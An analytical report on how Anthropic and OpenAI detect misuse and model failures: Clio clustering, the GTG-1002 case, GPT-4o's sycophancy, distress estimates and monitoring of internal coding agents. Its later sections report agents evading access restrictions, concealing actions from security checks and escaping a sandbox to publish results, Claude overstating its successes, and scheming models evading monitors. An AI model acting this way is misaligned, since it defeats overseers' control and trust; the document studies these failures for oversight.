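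Accuracy varied little by language, from 95.4% in English, 95.0% in Spanish, 94.4% in Japanese and 93.9% in Arabic to 92.7% in Georgian, the lowest of the 15 languages. Each language had only about 1,300 conversations, so many of the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. These figures cover only the ordinary conversations, so a safety team can't infer from them that Clio sorts harmful conversations equally well in every language.

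The team also checked individual steps by hand. They found that 96% of 200 summaries of real conversations were accurate. The model's main fault was leaving out some of the requests in long conversations with several topics. About 3% of the conversations in a typical cluster did not clearly belong there.

These results are good evidence that Clio can sort conversations by subject, but much weaker evidence that it can find an unnamed problem. Each subject in the main test had nearly a thousand conversations, and the testers supplied the 20 subject names for the scored part. A more direct test would be to hide ten examples of an unlisted failure among 19,000 ordinary conversations and check whether an analyst using Clio noticed them. Tamkin and colleagues report no such test, so Clio's recall for small, unexpected problems is unknown.

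For privacy, Clio has four layers of protection:

- The summarising model omits private details.
- The program drops clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts.
- The naming model omits private details again.
- A further model reads the finished descriptions and removes any that could still identify a person or a small organisation.

In an audit of 5,000 conversations, a model rated how much private information remained at each stage. It found some in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions. The model had classified 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly. Tamkin and colleagues found it difficult to apply formal mathematical privacy guarantees to free text, so they rely on several imperfect layers of protection and on tests like this one.

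The team estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81, including $45 for reading and summarising them. The estimate assumes conversations of about 1,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. At the same prices, summarising an agent's transcript a hundred times as long would cost about 2.5 cents, far less than a human reader would charge.

### What safety staff found with it

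Clio uncovered a spam network in late September, according to Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the post that accompanied the paper. Many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. A blogger may reasonably ask for keywords, and none of these conversations broke Anthropic's rules. Platformer, which interviewed the team, reports in *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats* that the cluster stood apart on Clio's map because the accounts did almost nothing else. The team referred it to the trust and safety staff, who found that the accounts were working together and removed them.

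This approach also led staff to a group of accounts that used the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and to others that were reselling access to Claude. In each case, a few authorised people reviewed the suspicious cluster and investigated the accounts before acting. Anthropic did not let Clio ban anyone automatically, because a cluster may include people who have done nothing wrong.

Staff also ran Clio when they expected surprises. After Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer in October 2024, the trust and safety team used clusters of conversations involving this ability to refine its safeguards and act against some accounts. Tamkin and colleagues do not describe any particular harm that the exercise uncovered, so its value is hard to judge. They give slightly more detail on the US elections that autumn, when most of the election-related activity that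 staff removed was ordinary campaign work that Anthropic's rules prohibit, such as writing campaign material.

Clio also helped Anthropic check the classifiers it uses to flag harmful conversations. The team had Claude score 500,000 conversations from 1 (not concerning) to 5 (extremely concerning), then compared the average score in each cluster with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and analysts then concentrated on the clusters where they differed.

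Clusters with high scores but few flags suggested that the classifiers were missing some conversations they should have flagged. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and only 31% in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. Clusters with low scores but many flags suggested false alarms. The classifiers had flagged people seeking help with their own CVs, programmers asking innocent security questions, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage a monster could do.

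Grouping the mistakes makes their cause easier to guess. A reviewer who sees one flagged CV may put it down to chance, but one who sees a cluster of them may suspect the personal details in every CV, which resemble those in conversations about tracking someone. Platformer reported that the trust and safety team refined the classifiers after Clio exposed the Dungeons & Dragons problem.

Claude's scores are another model's judgement, though they agreed well with human ratings on 200 conversations, with a rank correlation of 0.84. But if Claude and a classifier both miss some kind of harm, they will agree, and comparing them won't reveal the mistake. An unflagged conversation also doesn't mean the user got harmful material, because Claude may have refused.

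### Why a single event can vanish

The minimum cluster size protects users' privacy, because a description of something only three of them discussed might identify those three. It can also filter out the rare events that a near-miss team most wants to see.

Suppose Clio drops any cluster with fewer than 20 accounts, and one conversation in 100,000 concerns files lost through the chatbot's own commands. A sample of 500,000 conversations will contain about five of these, so Clio will drop the cluster even if it groups all five correctly. A sample of two million will contain 20 on average, but by chance nearly half of such samples will contain fewer.

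As Anthropic explains in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, it uses a different version of Clio for safety work. This version has no minimum cluster size and no final privacy check, and staff can trace its results to individual accounts. Anthropic restricts access to a small number of authorised people. They can also run it on some traffic from software that connects directly to Claude, but Anthropic excludes certain accounts, including those of trusted organisations whose contracts forbid it to retain their data.

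This removes the privacy obstacle for those few people, but the method still needs many similar conversations to reveal a problem. The k-means program puts every conversation in a cluster, so a uniquely alarming one may be grouped with loosely similar ones under a label that describes only the others. Tamkin and colleagues concede that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. A monitor that examines each conversation has a better chance of finding one, as does a search of stored transcripts once someone knows what to look for.

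People using either version may also miss a problem that affects only a few users. Anthropic set up the separate access mainly to find users who break its rules. The bookkeeper in Leeds and the other four people who lost files have broken none, so the staff with the full view may have little reason to look for them. Researchers interested in Claude's mistakes would use the version that drops small clusters.

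### Outside researchers try the tool

In 2026 Anthropic ran a pilot in which outside researchers designed studies for the tool (Anthropic, 2026). They came from a Stanford laboratory, an Oxford laboratory and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers wrote the questions and received cluster descriptions and counts, but never saw the conversations.

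That made bad questions hard to detect. Anthropic's researchers revise the wording of their questions many times over several weeks. The outsiders tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they could read. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked well on it gave misleading categories when Anthropic ran them on Claude's traffic. Anthropic withheld all the results for one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that the question was badly worded.

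In its guidance for independent researchers, *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), Anthropic warns that if a question requires Claude to criticise every conversation, Claude will find something to criticise, however trivial. The instructions for naming clusters also favour clear descriptions of harm, so a cluster of ordinary legal guidance can be named "uncredentialed legal advice". This bias improves recall but reduces precision. Two runs on the same conversations also produce different clusters. Anthropic advises researchers to let Claude give an answer such as "nothing notable", and not to use the clusters to measure how common a harm is.

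Anthropic also cautions against applying the 2024 accuracy figures to questions about Claude's behaviour, because the original tests covered only conversation topics. Those tests therefore did not validate using Clio to find conversations in which the model made a mistake.

Before releasing the results, Anthropic gave them to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users and could not. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source software project, because the cluster's description contained distinctive phrases. In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster in future studies, which will make small patterns of failure even harder for outside researchers to see. The new tool also merges some clusters that are too small to release, so a rare problem may appear only as part of a mixed group.

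Anthropic has reason to be cautious about sharing anything more detailed than cluster descriptions, because removing names from transcripts may give little protection. In December 2025 it published anonymised transcripts of 1,250 interviews with professionals, conducted by a different tool, Anthropic Interviewer. Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, re-identified some of the participants (Li, 2026). Northeastern Global News reported that she used an off-the-shelf language model to do it.

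When the outside studies revealed violations of Anthropic's rules, the company passed the aggregated results to its Safeguards team. It also shared most of these results with the researchers, but altered or removed descriptions of how users had bypassed its safeguards. These changes affected less than 5% of the categories in each study.

### Investigators who follow one case

When a cluster of accounts looks suspicious, someone still has to find out who is behind them and what they have done. Anthropic has a dedicated team for investigating misuse, Threat Intelligence, which is part of its Safeguards organisation. The team's best-known case is an espionage campaign by a group that Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) labels GTG-1002. The evidence came from deployment logs of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

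In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a suspicious operation whose individual tasks could look legitimate in isolation, but whose sustained activity eventually gave it away. Over the next ten days, investigators worked out how far the operation extended and banned accounts as they found them. They concluded with high confidence that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in attempts, a handful of them successful, to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies.

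Anthropic has not said how its investigators linked the accounts to one another or to China, or whether they used Clio to do so. It described some of the evidence that the work was mostly automated. The requests came faster than human hackers could have made them, and Claude took in far more data than it wrote out for people to read. The investigators estimated that AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the major steps. The investigators also used Claude to analyse the enormous amount of data in the case.

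Anthropic's public summary of the same title (2025) at first gave a rate of thousands of requests per second. A day after publication, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests, often multiple per second. Readers could not have worked out the right figure themselves, because Anthropic had not released the underlying logs.

Claude also overstated its success during the attacks, claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work and presenting public information as an important discovery. This inconvenienced the attackers, and it gives analysts another reason not to rely on a model's own summary. Anthropic wrote that its investigators had validated the successful intrusions but did not describe how.

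The company notified the authorities, industry partners and, where it thought appropriate, the affected organisations. It named none of them. It also improved its classifiers for cyber misuse, and began building prototypes to detect autonomous attacks earlier and developing better ways to investigate operations spread across many accounts. The report contains no figures on how well these changes worked.

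Outside critics objected that Anthropic had shared too little technical evidence. Security firms often publish indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses and file signatures that attackers leave behind, so that other organisations can search their own records for them. The GTG-1002 report lists none, so outsiders can neither look for the same attackers nor test the attribution to China. Anthropic may have shared more privately with the organisations it notified, but that would not have helped any victims its investigators had missed.

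Comparing cases can reveal a trend that no single case would show. Earlier in 2025, Anthropic (2025) had described a criminal operation, GTG-2002, in which attackers also used coding agents, but with much closer human direction than in GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations that the team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The investigators found that the way of working they first documented in GTG-1002 had spread to every class of attacker they examined, from state services to lone individuals.

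At least one case study in the September report also has a section for indicators of compromise. The cases include cyber operations, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. Anthropic chose them as the most notable and novel it had found, and cautions that they are not typical misuse, so readers cannot infer from them how common any of these activities is among Claude's users.

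## ChatGPT in 2025: flattery, mental-health crises and how rare harms are counted

In April 2025 OpenAI discovered that an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, had made the chatbot sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them whether or not they were right. It also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second of two post-mortems. The article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which it supplied.

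OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched usage and user feedback over the weekend, and on Sunday night they responded by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

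OpenAI had seen signs of trouble before the April update. In March, chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, according to a New York Times investigation that The Star republished as *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). Withdrawing the update therefore could not have removed whatever had prompted these emails.

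### What OpenAI knew before the release

| Evidence | Kind of record | What it suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat and personality | Tests | The model generally looked good |
| Safety tests that could block a release | Tests | No reason to stop, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users |
| An A/B test, which gives a few real users the new version and compares their ratings and usage with other users' | Deployment | Users seemed to like it |
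| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Tests | Some testers felt that the model was slightly off |

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The company therefore had to weigh the update's good figures against the views of a few experienced people who disliked how the update felt. It released the update, mainly because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

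*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the Khaleej Times version of a New York Times investigation, describes a more explicit warning. Four employees said that users were more likely to return daily to the ChatGPT version known internally as HH. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user. Three employees said that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, because some testers were more worried about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the team's concerns stayed in the Slack channel and never reached the test results, which would have been a failure to escalate them.

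The good A/B figures were also weak evidence that the training had gone well, because the test partly measured the same kind of feedback the model had been trained to get. The update added a reward signal, one of the scores that guide training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test used thumbs-up ratings as one of its measures. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

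A remark that a model "feels off" gives a manager little to weigh against a rise in daily use. The testers might have had more success if they had counted failures in a small test. For example, they could have spent an afternoon writing 40 conversations in which the user was plainly mistaken and checking how often each version agreed with the user. A result of 6 for the old version and 19 for the new one (invented figures) would have given the manager a specific fault to consider.

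### New rules for a release

Before April, OpenAI had used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to block releases. It now promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block one. A qualitative warning could be enough to block a launch, even if the A/B test looked good. OpenAI also began adding sycophancy tests to the release process, planned a trial phase with volunteers for some updates, and promised to announce even subtle changes. The software developer Willison (2025), who had found the first post-mortem thin, compared the second to a good review of a service outage.

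OpenAI did not say who would give the approval or how serious a tester's misgivings had to be to stop a release. Such a rule is harder to keep when managers are worried about usage, and the commercial pressure continued. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year, according to New York Times passages quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*.

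### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI published estimates from ChatGPT's deployment logs in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

| Possible signs of | Users active in a given week | Messages | Claimed fall in undesired responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% |
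| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% | About 80% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is about 1.2 million. The Australian Psychological Society gave the first of these figures in *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. Adding the rows would count some people twice, because one person may show several kinds of distress. The suicide figure for users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages includes suicidal thoughts and implicit signs.

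OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to define each category and the responses it wanted. Emotional reliance, for instance, includes an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. The mental-health guide also covers isolated delusions, but the published figure of 0.07% covers only possible emergencies related to psychosis or mania. Clinicians told the New York Times that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking.

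None of these percentages measures harm caused by ChatGPT. A person may already be in crisis and get a helpful answer, while another may develop a delusion without writing anything that a classifier recognises. OpenAI gave no comparable estimate for the spring, so the figures can't be used to tell whether the sycophantic update made such crises worse.

For its claimed reductions, OpenAI compared an October update with the 15 August version of GPT-5, not with April's GPT-4o. It did not publish the starting rates, so a 65% reduction could mean that undesired responses in such conversations fell from 20 in 100 to 7, or from 2 in 100 to fewer than 1.

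OpenAI did publish scores on deliberately difficult tests. The share of acceptable responses rose from 27% to 92% for mental health and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), language models graded the responses, and staff had built the tests around cases that existing models handled badly. The old model was certain to score low on conversations chosen because it had failed on them, so some of the gain might appear with any new model that failed on different conversations, even if it was no better overall. OpenAI cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

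### How far the clinicians agreed

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners wrote ideal responses for OpenAI, rated its models' responses or advised on its approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to serious mental-health situations and found that the new GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o, depending on the category.

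The experts agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of their ratings, which OpenAI described as fair reliability. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two clinicians agree on 74% of responses and each calls half of them desirable, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.74 − 0.50)/0.50, or 0.48. If each calls 80% desirable, chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, and kappa falls to about 0.19. OpenAI did not publish the proportions needed to tell which case is closer.

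The comparison still has some value despite the clinicians' disagreement. If they did not know which model had written each response, random disagreement would tend to blur the difference between models rather than create one, but OpenAI did not say whether they knew. The disagreement also limits how well an automated grader can perform, because about one response in four has no single expert answer to match.

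### Why most flags are wrong

OpenAI estimates that 1 message in 10,000 involves psychosis or mania. Suppose a classifier finds every such message and wrongly flags only 1% of the others. In a million messages, it will flag all 100 real cases and 9,999 of the other 999,900 messages, so only about 1 flag in 100 will be correct.

In general, with *p* for the share of messages that are real cases, *r* for recall and *f* for the share of other messages that the classifier wrongly flags:

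precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

In this example, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 1 in 10,000 ordinary messages if half of its flags were to be real. OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote that compares its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. It did not publish its classifiers' precision or recall.

Checking every flag would require a large staff. A hypothetical chatbot that handles 10 million messages a day would produce about 101,000 flags, of which 1,000 are real. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each flag and reads for six hours a day can check 180, so the company would need about 560 reviewers. Each would see fewer than two real cases a day, and someone who has correctly dismissed a hundred flags may easily dismiss the next one even if it is real.

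A slower, more accurate model could screen the flags before reviewers see them. If it keeps 95% of the real cases and 2% of the false alarms, about 2,950 flags a day remain, which 17 reviewers can handle. Roughly a third of those are real. But this screening loses 50 real cases a day, and the estimate assumes that the second model doesn't make the same mistakes as the first, which is optimistic if the same company trained both.

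Trends are even harder to measure. If the real cases double from one month to the next, flags per million messages rise by only 1%, from 10,099 to 10,198. If the real cases stay the same but a new slang expression raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.1%, flags rise by 10%. A manager who watches the number of flags would miss the doubling and mistake the effect of the slang for a rise in real cases.

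Analysts can subtract the false alarms they expect, but only if they know the false-alarm rate very precisely. If the rate is really 0.995% and they assume 1%, they will estimate 50 real cases per million messages instead of 100. Reading a random sample avoids this problem but takes far longer. A sample of 100,000 messages contains about 10 real cases, give or take 3 by chance, so finding 15 in the next sample would not establish that real cases had become more common.

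Counting users instead of messages can multiply the errors. If one flagged message is enough to count a person, and people send 50 messages a week, then with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 messages, about 0.05% of users would be wrongly counted each week. That is close to the 0.07% that OpenAI reported for psychosis and mania. OpenAI did not explain how it estimated the number of users from their messages, so its estimate may not have this weakness. The New York Times reported only that a team under Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, had analysed a statistical sample of conversations.

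The claimed improvement also depends on the classifier. A model rarely mishandles a conversation in which nothing is wrong, so the rate of undesired responses would fall if the later sample contained more false alarms, even if the model had not improved. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can significantly change its numbers and that future figures may not be comparable.

### Anthropic's count of disempowering conversations

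In *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers and two outside co-authors tried to count a broader kind of harm, which they call disempowerment. They looked for conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not their own, or act against their values. They used Clio to analyse logs of 1,499,397 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025.

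A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales. The rates below come from a summary Anthropic published and are shares of the full sample.

| Scale | Example of a mild case | A severe case | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
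| Reality distortion | Claude lets a mistaken statistic pass | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user sometimes asks for Claude's opinion on values | The user systematically hands over moral judgement | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user asks whether to send a message now | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

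Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe on at least one scale, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

These ratings describe potential harm, since a transcript seldom shows what someone truly values or does next. Sharma and colleagues searched separately for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some of them ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In another 0.018%, users typically regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted. The team thinks both figures are probably underestimates, because people may never return to the same conversation to report what happened.

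The severe rates may be too high or too low. To check Claude's ratings, one person labelled 50 English conversations on seven scales (the three above and four for risk factors such as vulnerability). Claude matched the label exactly in 74% of the 350 ratings and came within one level in 96%. The team deliberately included extra severe cases, which helps to show whether Claude recognises them but gives little evidence about false alarms in ordinary traffic. Even if Claude had made no false severe ratings in 50 ordinary conversations, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 6%. A rate of about 1% among the 110,233 screened conversations would be enough to produce every severe case of reality distortion in the study.

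There were also errors in the other direction. In a trial on 5,000 conversations that users had rated, the small screening model discarded about 12% of those rated moderate or severe. The paper's narrow confidence intervals account for sampling error but not for either kind of mistake.

The cluster descriptions revealed some false alarms that the percentages alone would not have shown. One scale was meant to find users who treated Claude as an authority, such as a master. Among the 539 conversations rated moderate or severe, the second most common group consisted of users who instead made Claude call them master. A cluster rated as moderate action distortion contained people who had Claude write complete news articles for online platforms, which is little evidence that they had lost control of their lives.

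Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the team studied trends using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The rise also appeared within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain it. But different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles. Better models may also have given users fewer basic failures to complain about, which would increase the share of moderate and severe cases among rated conversations. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any one cause.

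Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average, which supports OpenAI's April conclusion that such ratings can favour agreeable answers. Ratings were below average when users appeared to regret acting on Claude's advice, but above average when they appeared to have accepted a false belief. A team that relied on complaints would therefore miss many of the people who were most convinced of false beliefs.

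### Who can check the companies

OpenAI and Anthropic each chose which harms to count, wrote the definitions, ran the classifiers and decided what to publish. Their figures are not directly comparable. OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis and mania is a share of users in a week, while Anthropic's 0.076% for severe reality distortion is a share of conversations, and the two companies define the problem differently.

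Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in January 2025, disputed Altman's claim in October that the company had mitigated the serious mental-health issues. Futurism's *Move Fast and Break Teens* reports that he accused OpenAI of giving in to competitive pressure. Adler had also studied the full log of Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT. Brooks had no history of mental illness but spent about three weeks in a state of paranoia before he broke free with help from another chatbot, according to Fortune (2025). A complete log like this can show outsiders how a delusion develops, which a percentage can't, but not how many other people have had the same experience.

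Reporters at the New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. This is independent evidence that serious cases exist, but it doesn't establish a rate because nobody knows how many cases the reporters missed. The newspaper also reported that experts agreed GPT-5 was safer, which supports OpenAI's claim of improvement but not its 65% figure.

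Anthropic has published its rating instructions, so other companies and researchers can apply them to their own conversations, but they still can't re-rate the original 1.5 million. A more useful outside check would be for independent clinicians to rate a random sample of flagged and unflagged conversations, under strict privacy rules and without seeing the classifier's ratings. The unflagged conversations matter most because they are the only way to estimate what the classifier missed.

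Both companies have also recognised that a single message or conversation may be too small a unit to analyse. Anthropic suggests studying patterns across a user's conversations, since its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges. OpenAI has since tested "safety summaries" as part of its work to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. That work covers self-harm and harm to others, so it may not help someone whose delusion involves neither.

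## OpenAI's review of its own coding agents

OpenAI's staff use coding agents, which write and run software, on the company's own systems. Some of these agents can read the code behind OpenAI's safeguards and might try to change it. In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor that reads nearly all of the deployment logs from its internal coding agents. The trade publication SecurityBrief reported the details in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026).

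### From a finished session to a human reviewer

The monitor uses OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking model. When an employee's session with an agent ends, the monitor receives the whole transcript, including the agent's chain of thought and every tool call and result. It checks for behaviour that conflicts with the employee's intentions or with the company's security and compliance rules. Within 30 minutes it assigns a category and a severity level, and alerts staff if something looks wrong. Staff read only the suspicious sessions, which limits how much of their colleagues' work they see.

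In its first five months, the system reviewed tens of millions of transcripts. About 1,000 set off moderate-severity alerts, which went to members of the Safety Oversight group and the Security Incident Response and Investigation group. At about seven a day, there were few enough for people to examine each one properly. Many of the 1,000 came from red-teaming, in which staff deliberately provoke misbehaviour, so the figure can't be used to estimate how often ordinary work sets off these alerts.

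No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming, where a model consistently pursues a hidden aim. Less than 0.1% of the traffic went unmonitored, mainly in custom or local set-ups.

At least one case led OpenAI to rewrite its developer prompt, the standing instructions for the agent. When a system denied an agent access, the agent tried several ways round the restriction and concealed what it was doing before it settled on a permitted method. OpenAI concluded that the prompt had encouraged this persistence. After the rewrite, similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop.

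### What a count of zero can establish

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that a clean record may prove little. If a complication has not occurred in *n* operations, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about 3/*n*, provided *n* is above 30. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without a death can therefore rule out only a death rate above about 3%.

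Surgeons rarely overlook a death, but a monitor can overlook a bad transcript. Suppose serious misbehaviour occurs in a share *p* of transcripts and the monitor recognises a share *r* of those cases. Each transcript then has a chance of *pr* of setting off a top-level alert, and the chance that *n* transcripts set off none is:

(1 − *pr*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*npr*)

This falls to 5% when *npr* is about 3, so the upper limit on the true rate is:

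*p* ≤ 3/(*nr*)

The table applies this to 20 million transcripts, an invented figure within OpenAI's "tens of millions".

| Recall for top-level cases | Upper limit on the true rate | Serious cases that this rate implies |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 6.7 million | 3 |
| 50% | 1 in 3.3 million | 6 |
| 10% | 1 in 670,000 | 30 |
| 1% | 1 in 67,000 | 300 |

The last column is the same for any number of transcripts. A company that reads ten times as many can claim a rate ten times lower, but its logs could still contain 3/*r* serious cases. If the monitor can't detect some kind of misbehaviour at all, clean transcripts set no limit on how common it could be, however many there are.

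The formula also assumes that cases are independent and equally easy to recognise, but neither is likely. Copies of one model share its faults, and a monitor that misses a kind of case once will probably miss it again. A scheming model would also try to make its actions look harmless, so recall may well be lowest for scheming, of which OpenAI counted zero cases.

Sessions that the monitor doesn't cover need to be considered separately. In the invented example, they make up 0.1% of the traffic, or about 20,000 sessions, and the count of zero doesn't include them. They also aren't a random sample, since a custom set-up may lack other safeguards too.

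### How much the monitor misses

OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor missed in open-ended real use. But the monitor had flagged every session that employees reported separately, and had also found cases that might otherwise have gone unnoticed.

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), objects that this result means little if employees catch only obvious misbehaviour. In an invented example, 40 of 100 bad sessions are obvious and 60 are subtle. Employees report 15 of the obvious ones. The monitor catches all 40 obvious sessions and 5 subtle ones. It has flagged every session that employees reported and 30 others, but its recall is only 45%.

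The number of employee reports also matters, but Tarre does not give it. If employees reported 30 sessions and the monitor caught them all, it could still be missing up to about 10% of similar sessions.

One objection is that employee reports are too weak a standard for judging the monitor, and that OpenAI should test it against attacks designed to evade it. One of the monitor's developers replied publicly that a model would first have to devise such an attack, and that current models would probably reveal the plan in their chain of thought, where the monitor could read it. The developer also called red-teaming the monitor a high priority. In response to the concern that a model might cover for a copy of itself, the developer said that several monitors, including older models, read every transcript.

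The reply is reasonable for a model that writes down its plans, but it means the monitor's recall depends on the model doing so, and later models may not.

A more direct way to test the monitor is to give it transcripts that contain a known harmful action. In one such test, an agent tried to sabotage code changes, and OpenAI's latest monitor performed perfectly. OpenAI cautioned that the test was easier for the monitor in several ways than real use.

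GovAI wants companies to follow these planted transcripts through the whole process, because a later filter or a human reviewer may discard what the monitor flagged. If the monitor flags 90% of them, a filter passes on 80% of those, and reviewers escalate 75% of what they receive, only 54% reach someone who can act. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag planted attacks but not how many of these attacks reach a human reviewer. GovAI also asks companies to report the share of activity they monitor in each type of deployment and the time between an attack and its detection.

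### A research model that kept trying

The March system's 30 minutes begin when a session ends. Review is therefore quick for a ten-minute session, but if an agent works for three days and does something harmful in the first hour, the alert may arrive almost three days after the harm. OpenAI recognised that faster review would be more valuable and might eventually allow checks on actions before the agent takes them.

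The delay matters more for agents that work alone for a long time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a research model trained for very long tasks, the same model that disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. OpenAI gave some staff access to the model, then paused its internal use after they saw it behave in ways that the company's tests had not captured.

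Earlier models usually gave up when a sandbox blocked them, but this one often kept trying. In one internal evaluation, it was instructed to share its results only on the company's Slack, but the rules of the public benchmark it was working on required participants to publish theirs on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's rules, spending about an hour finding a way past the sandbox's limits and then publishing its results. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

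In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and disguised part of what it was doing from an automatic security check. It stated its purpose openly in its reasoning and in its comments to the user. A monitor reading the whole transcript could have recognised the intention, although each step might have looked acceptable on its own.

A test can be misleading simply because it is too short. A hypothetical agent with a 2% chance of breaking a limit in each hour of work would break one in about 1 in 300 ten-minute tests, so a hundred tests may well miss the problem. Over a three-day session, the chance that it would break a limit at least once is 77%.

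### New tests, more training and a different monitor

OpenAI used the failures it had seen to write adversarial evaluations, which are tests designed to provoke similar behaviour. It found that its models retained instructions less well during long runs. After it trained the research model to retain them, the model behaved acceptably for longer. OpenAI reports that improvement on the incident-based tests led to safer behaviour in real use, but gives no figures.

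Tests of this kind cover only failures that somebody noticed, and they can overstate how much a model has improved if it trained on the same cases. To check for this, a company with 30 recorded incidents could train on 20 and hold back the other 10 for testing. If the model improved much more on the 20 than on the 10, it would have learnt those cases more than the general lesson. OpenAI does not say whether it held any incidents back.

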